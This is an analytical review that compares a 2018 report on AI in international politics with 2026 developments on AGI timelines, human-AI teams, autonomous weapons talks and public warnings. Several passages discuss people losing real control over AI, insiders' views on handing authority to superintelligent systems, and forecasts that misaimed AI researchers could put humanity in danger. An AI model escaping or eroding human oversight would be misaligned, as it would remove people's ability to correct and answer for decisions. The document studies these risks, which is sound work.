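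The crash also raises a problem for their proposal. The Tesla and its driver were already a kind of centaur, with a human formally in charge, and the human check failed. As a machine improves, its human partner has less reason to watch it and gets less practice at taking over. Bryce and Parakilas recommend designing and testing interfaces with extreme care, which may reduce the problem but is unlikely to remove it.

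Bryce and Parakilas also had a political reason for wanting centaurs. They regarded accountability as a key principle of liberal democracy, and if a person makes the final decision, somebody can answer for it. The "black box" problem makes this difficult, because non-specialists can't follow how a complex AI system reaches its conclusions. A minister who can't examine the reasoning behind a recommendation has little basis for rejecting it, but still takes the blame if it goes wrong. Bryce and Parakilas added that responsibility is especially hard to assign when the harm is indirect or delayed. They wanted governments to settle liability without stifling innovation, but didn't explain how.

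The evidence that such teams perform better is mixed. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro and two colleagues at MIT pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, human–AI teams did worse than the better partner working alone. Teams tended to do worse than that partner when making decisions and better when creating content. They also did better when the human was the stronger partner. The experiments dated from 2020 to 2023, so they used much weaker AI than today's.

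In forecasting, people have since lost most of their lead over AI. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), the firm Good Judgment still argues for combining AI with superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting events. The firm sells superforecasters' work, so it has an interest in the answer, and its argument doesn't show that the combination beats AI alone. Accountability is a stronger reason to keep people involved, since a government might reasonably accept a slightly worse forecast to keep somebody answerable for the decision.

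### The six recommendations

Bryce and Parakilas end with six recommendations:

- Countries should develop their own AI experts, drawn from a broad range of people, to avoid depending on the US and China and to reduce bias.
- Companies, governments and foundations should fund humanitarian AI on a not-for-profit basis, because it is unlikely to make money soon.
- People outside the field should learn what AI can and can't do, and AI developers need more "soft" skills.
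- Public and private developers should work closely together, particularly in defence.
- Engineers and policymakers should write codes of practice together, with some lessons from the regulation of arms and trade.
- Developers and regulators should design the interfaces between people and machines carefully and keep reviewing them.

The recommendations have no budgets or deadlines, so it is hard to tell whether any government has followed them. The one on codes of practice also needs more explanation, because Bryce and Parakilas warn that regulating AI may be fundamentally different from regulating arms or trade but don't describe the difference. One likely difference is that anyone with a program can copy it at almost no cost, which makes software harder for inspectors to count and customs officers to stop than physical goods such as missiles.

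### How far away is human-level AI?

Bryce and Parakilas thought that artificial general intelligence would probably take "decades, or perhaps centuries", so they concentrated on nearer uses of AI. They defined it as AI able to do any cognitive or operational task that now needs human intelligence. To show how limited machines were, they cited a 2012 paper and wrote that a computer could sort thousands of cat pictures and still fail to recognise a cat with its face out of view.

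AI has advanced much faster than this example suggests. Anthropic, an AI company, says its model Claude wrote over 90 per cent of the company's codebase in September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026). The executive summary's prediction that AI would very likely stay "somewhat mundane" for the foreseeable future was wrong.

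The date for AGI is harder to judge. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey in which the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25 per cent chance that it comes by 2039. The superforecasters' median date was 2047.

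The institute defined AGI differently from the 2018 report. Under its definition, an AGI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks, and cost no more than five times as much as human labour. An AI could meet this definition without being able to do physical work such as clearing a minefield. The 2018 definition includes physical work, so the same experts might well have predicted a later date for it.

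A median of 2050 is 32 years after the report, which fits "decades". But forecasters have recently underestimated how fast AI would progress. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most, with experts somewhat closer. As a small example, experts in the institute's own survey predicted that by the end of 2026 the best AI would have an 80 per cent success rate on software tasks that take a human expert 3 hours 24 minutes. Before the survey closed in May, a model had already reached 3 hours 6 minutes.

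The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives much earlier dates. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) give a 35–65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. They wrote quickly, warned of possible modelling errors and relied heavily on one outside estimate of how fast Anthropic is progressing. Their forecast is serious but could be badly wrong. If such AI does arrive before 2028, it will come before the period covered by the 2018 report ends.

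The best defence of Bryce and Parakilas is that their report looked only 10 to 15 years ahead, to 2028–2033. AI that can also do every physical task may not exist by then. This does little to support the estimate of "perhaps centuries", since the median expert gives only a 20 per cent chance that such AI will arrive after 2100 or never. It also doesn't fully justify setting AGI aside, because AI that could do all office work by 2033 would transform international politics even if it couldn't do manual work.

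### Will people still make the top decisions?

Bryce and Parakilas thought it "safe to assume" that AI wouldn't replace people at the highest level of decision-making. They cited the complexity of politics and strong resistance to giving machines responsibility, which they saw in the debates over self-driving cars and robotic weapons. They considered a robot president or foreign minister a very distant prospect. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, named an AI system called Diella as a minister for public procurement, but he kept legal responsibility for it.

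By November 2026, leaders of AI companies were arguing in public about how much authority to hand over to AI. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Mills also cited Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, speaking in favour of turning "life-critical" decisions over to AI. Supporters compare this with self-driving cars, arguing that once the machine is clearly safer, it makes sense for people to drive far less.

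Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reports that Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wants people to surrender their free will. Amodei distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as designing a cancer drug, and wanted AI to remain subject to democratic processes. Sam Altman, head of rival company OpenAI, called a gradual handover of society's future a "terrible idea". Axios, which published Mills's article, stood by it.

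Both chief executives have publicly rejected rule by AI, which supports Bryce and Parakilas. According to Mills, Amodei has said that people should stay in charge even in many cases where AI would make better decisions. This is close to the case for accountability in the 2018 chapters. Still, the views Mills reports from inside Anthropic make Bryce and Parakilas's assumption look less safe than it did.

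A more serious objection is that people might keep the top jobs without understanding what they approve. Castro quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who fears that within 5 to 20 years nobody will understand finance, politics or science. If a foreign minister signs whatever an AI recommends because nobody in the ministry can check it, the minister is making the decision only formally. Bryce and Parakilas partly foresaw this when they wrote about the black box problem and predicted that AI would play a growing part in the context in which leaders decide. Their prediction could therefore come true even if people have little real control.

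### Would a ban on autonomous weapons help?

Bryce and Parakilas wrote that moving towards a ban on autonomous weapons "could be a useful strategy". One unusual reason was that they thought the argument over "killer robots" was obscuring AI's many non-lethal uses. They thought that settling whether a robot should be allowed to decide to kill could make room to discuss those uses.

They doubted that a ban would stop the capability, because private companies were developing much of the technology, as Cummings had argued. They also thought the weapons might not change the balance of power. An autonomous strike aircraft has more endurance and its loss matters less, but a piloted one is more flexible. Cyberweapons that could learn and adapt might be an exception.

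UN experts were already discussing "meaningful human control" over autonomous weapons in April 2018. The International Committee of the Red Cross used the same phrase in the title of a warning, *Autonomous weapons* (2026), issued on 18 November during talks in Geneva. Three days later, the 128 participating states agreed to start drafting an international instrument over the next two years, according to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026).

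About 100 countries wanted legally binding rules, but the US, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026). The states left open whether the eventual rules will be binding. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the talks, called the result a significant step (Ziegler, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, 2026). Campaigners at Stop Killer Robots called it the lowest common denominator.

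More than eight years after the report, states haven't settled the question that Bryce and Parakilas hoped to get out of the way. But it hasn't crowded out other questions, so the argument that it would has held up poorly. While diplomats met in Geneva, AI leaders were arguing about human control. Americans were also worried about electricity costs, and Castro cites a survey in which 57 per cent opposed building a data centre in their community.

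Their doubt that the capability could be stopped has held up better. According to Mills, Amodei argued in February 2026 that democracies may eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deploy them first. Governments that dislike the weapons could use the same argument to stay out of a ban.

A ban can be worthwhile even when the weapon is easy to make, as the landmine pledge in Bryce's 2016 preface suggests. But inspectors would find it harder to check for autonomy than to check a stockpile of mines, because a software update might make a remotely piloted drone autonomous with no visible change. Bryce and Parakilas don't discuss how inspectors would check a ban, although treaty monitoring is their main example of what AI could do.

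### Do extreme warnings get in the way?

Bryce and Parakilas complained that public discussion of AI tends towards extremes. They cited a warning by the technology entrepreneur Elon Musk in August 2017 that AI posed "vastly more risk" than North Korea, and were equally dismissive of visions of an automated paradise. They accepted that AI carries significant risks, but thought that such warnings often crowd out sober analysis of how it will change international politics in the near term. Musk's remark shows that the warnings were dramatic, but not that they displaced other work.

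By 2026, people who build the most advanced systems were giving similar warnings. VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported some of these warnings in September in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, days after OpenAI's leaders had described AI as entering a frightening and uncontrollable phase. Such people may exaggerate the power of their own products, but they also know more than outsiders about their companies' unreleased systems.

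Lifland and colleagues put catastrophic risk first. They call it "incredibly urgent" to pause or substantially slow the development of the most advanced AI, ideally through an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. They expect AI that can replace human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, and they don't think companies are on track to give it the right aims. They think using such a system to build more capable ones would put humanity in an extremely bad position.

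This is an extreme warning, but it is also near-term analysis with dates and probabilities. Bryce and Parakilas's contrast between extreme warnings and near-term analysis made more sense when the worst dangers seemed decades away. If Lifland and colleagues are even roughly right about the dates, an analysis of the next few years that leaves out catastrophe is incomplete.

The executive summary of the 2018 report offers a partial reply, which is that managing AI better in the near term might also help reduce longer-term risks. One of Amodei's proposals fits this idea. As Castro describes it, people would keep meaningful supervision over AI that helps build its successors, a rule companies could adopt now against a danger that may come later. The proposal is also close to the report's recommendation on interfaces.

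Other recommendations fit less well. If more countries build up their own AI expertise, more governments may have to agree before a pause can work. Lifland and colleagues already worry that China could steal the method for training an AI researcher, and perhaps the finished model. Codes of practice might help outsiders notice a dangerous project, but Bryce and Parakilas don't propose giving anyone the power to stop one.
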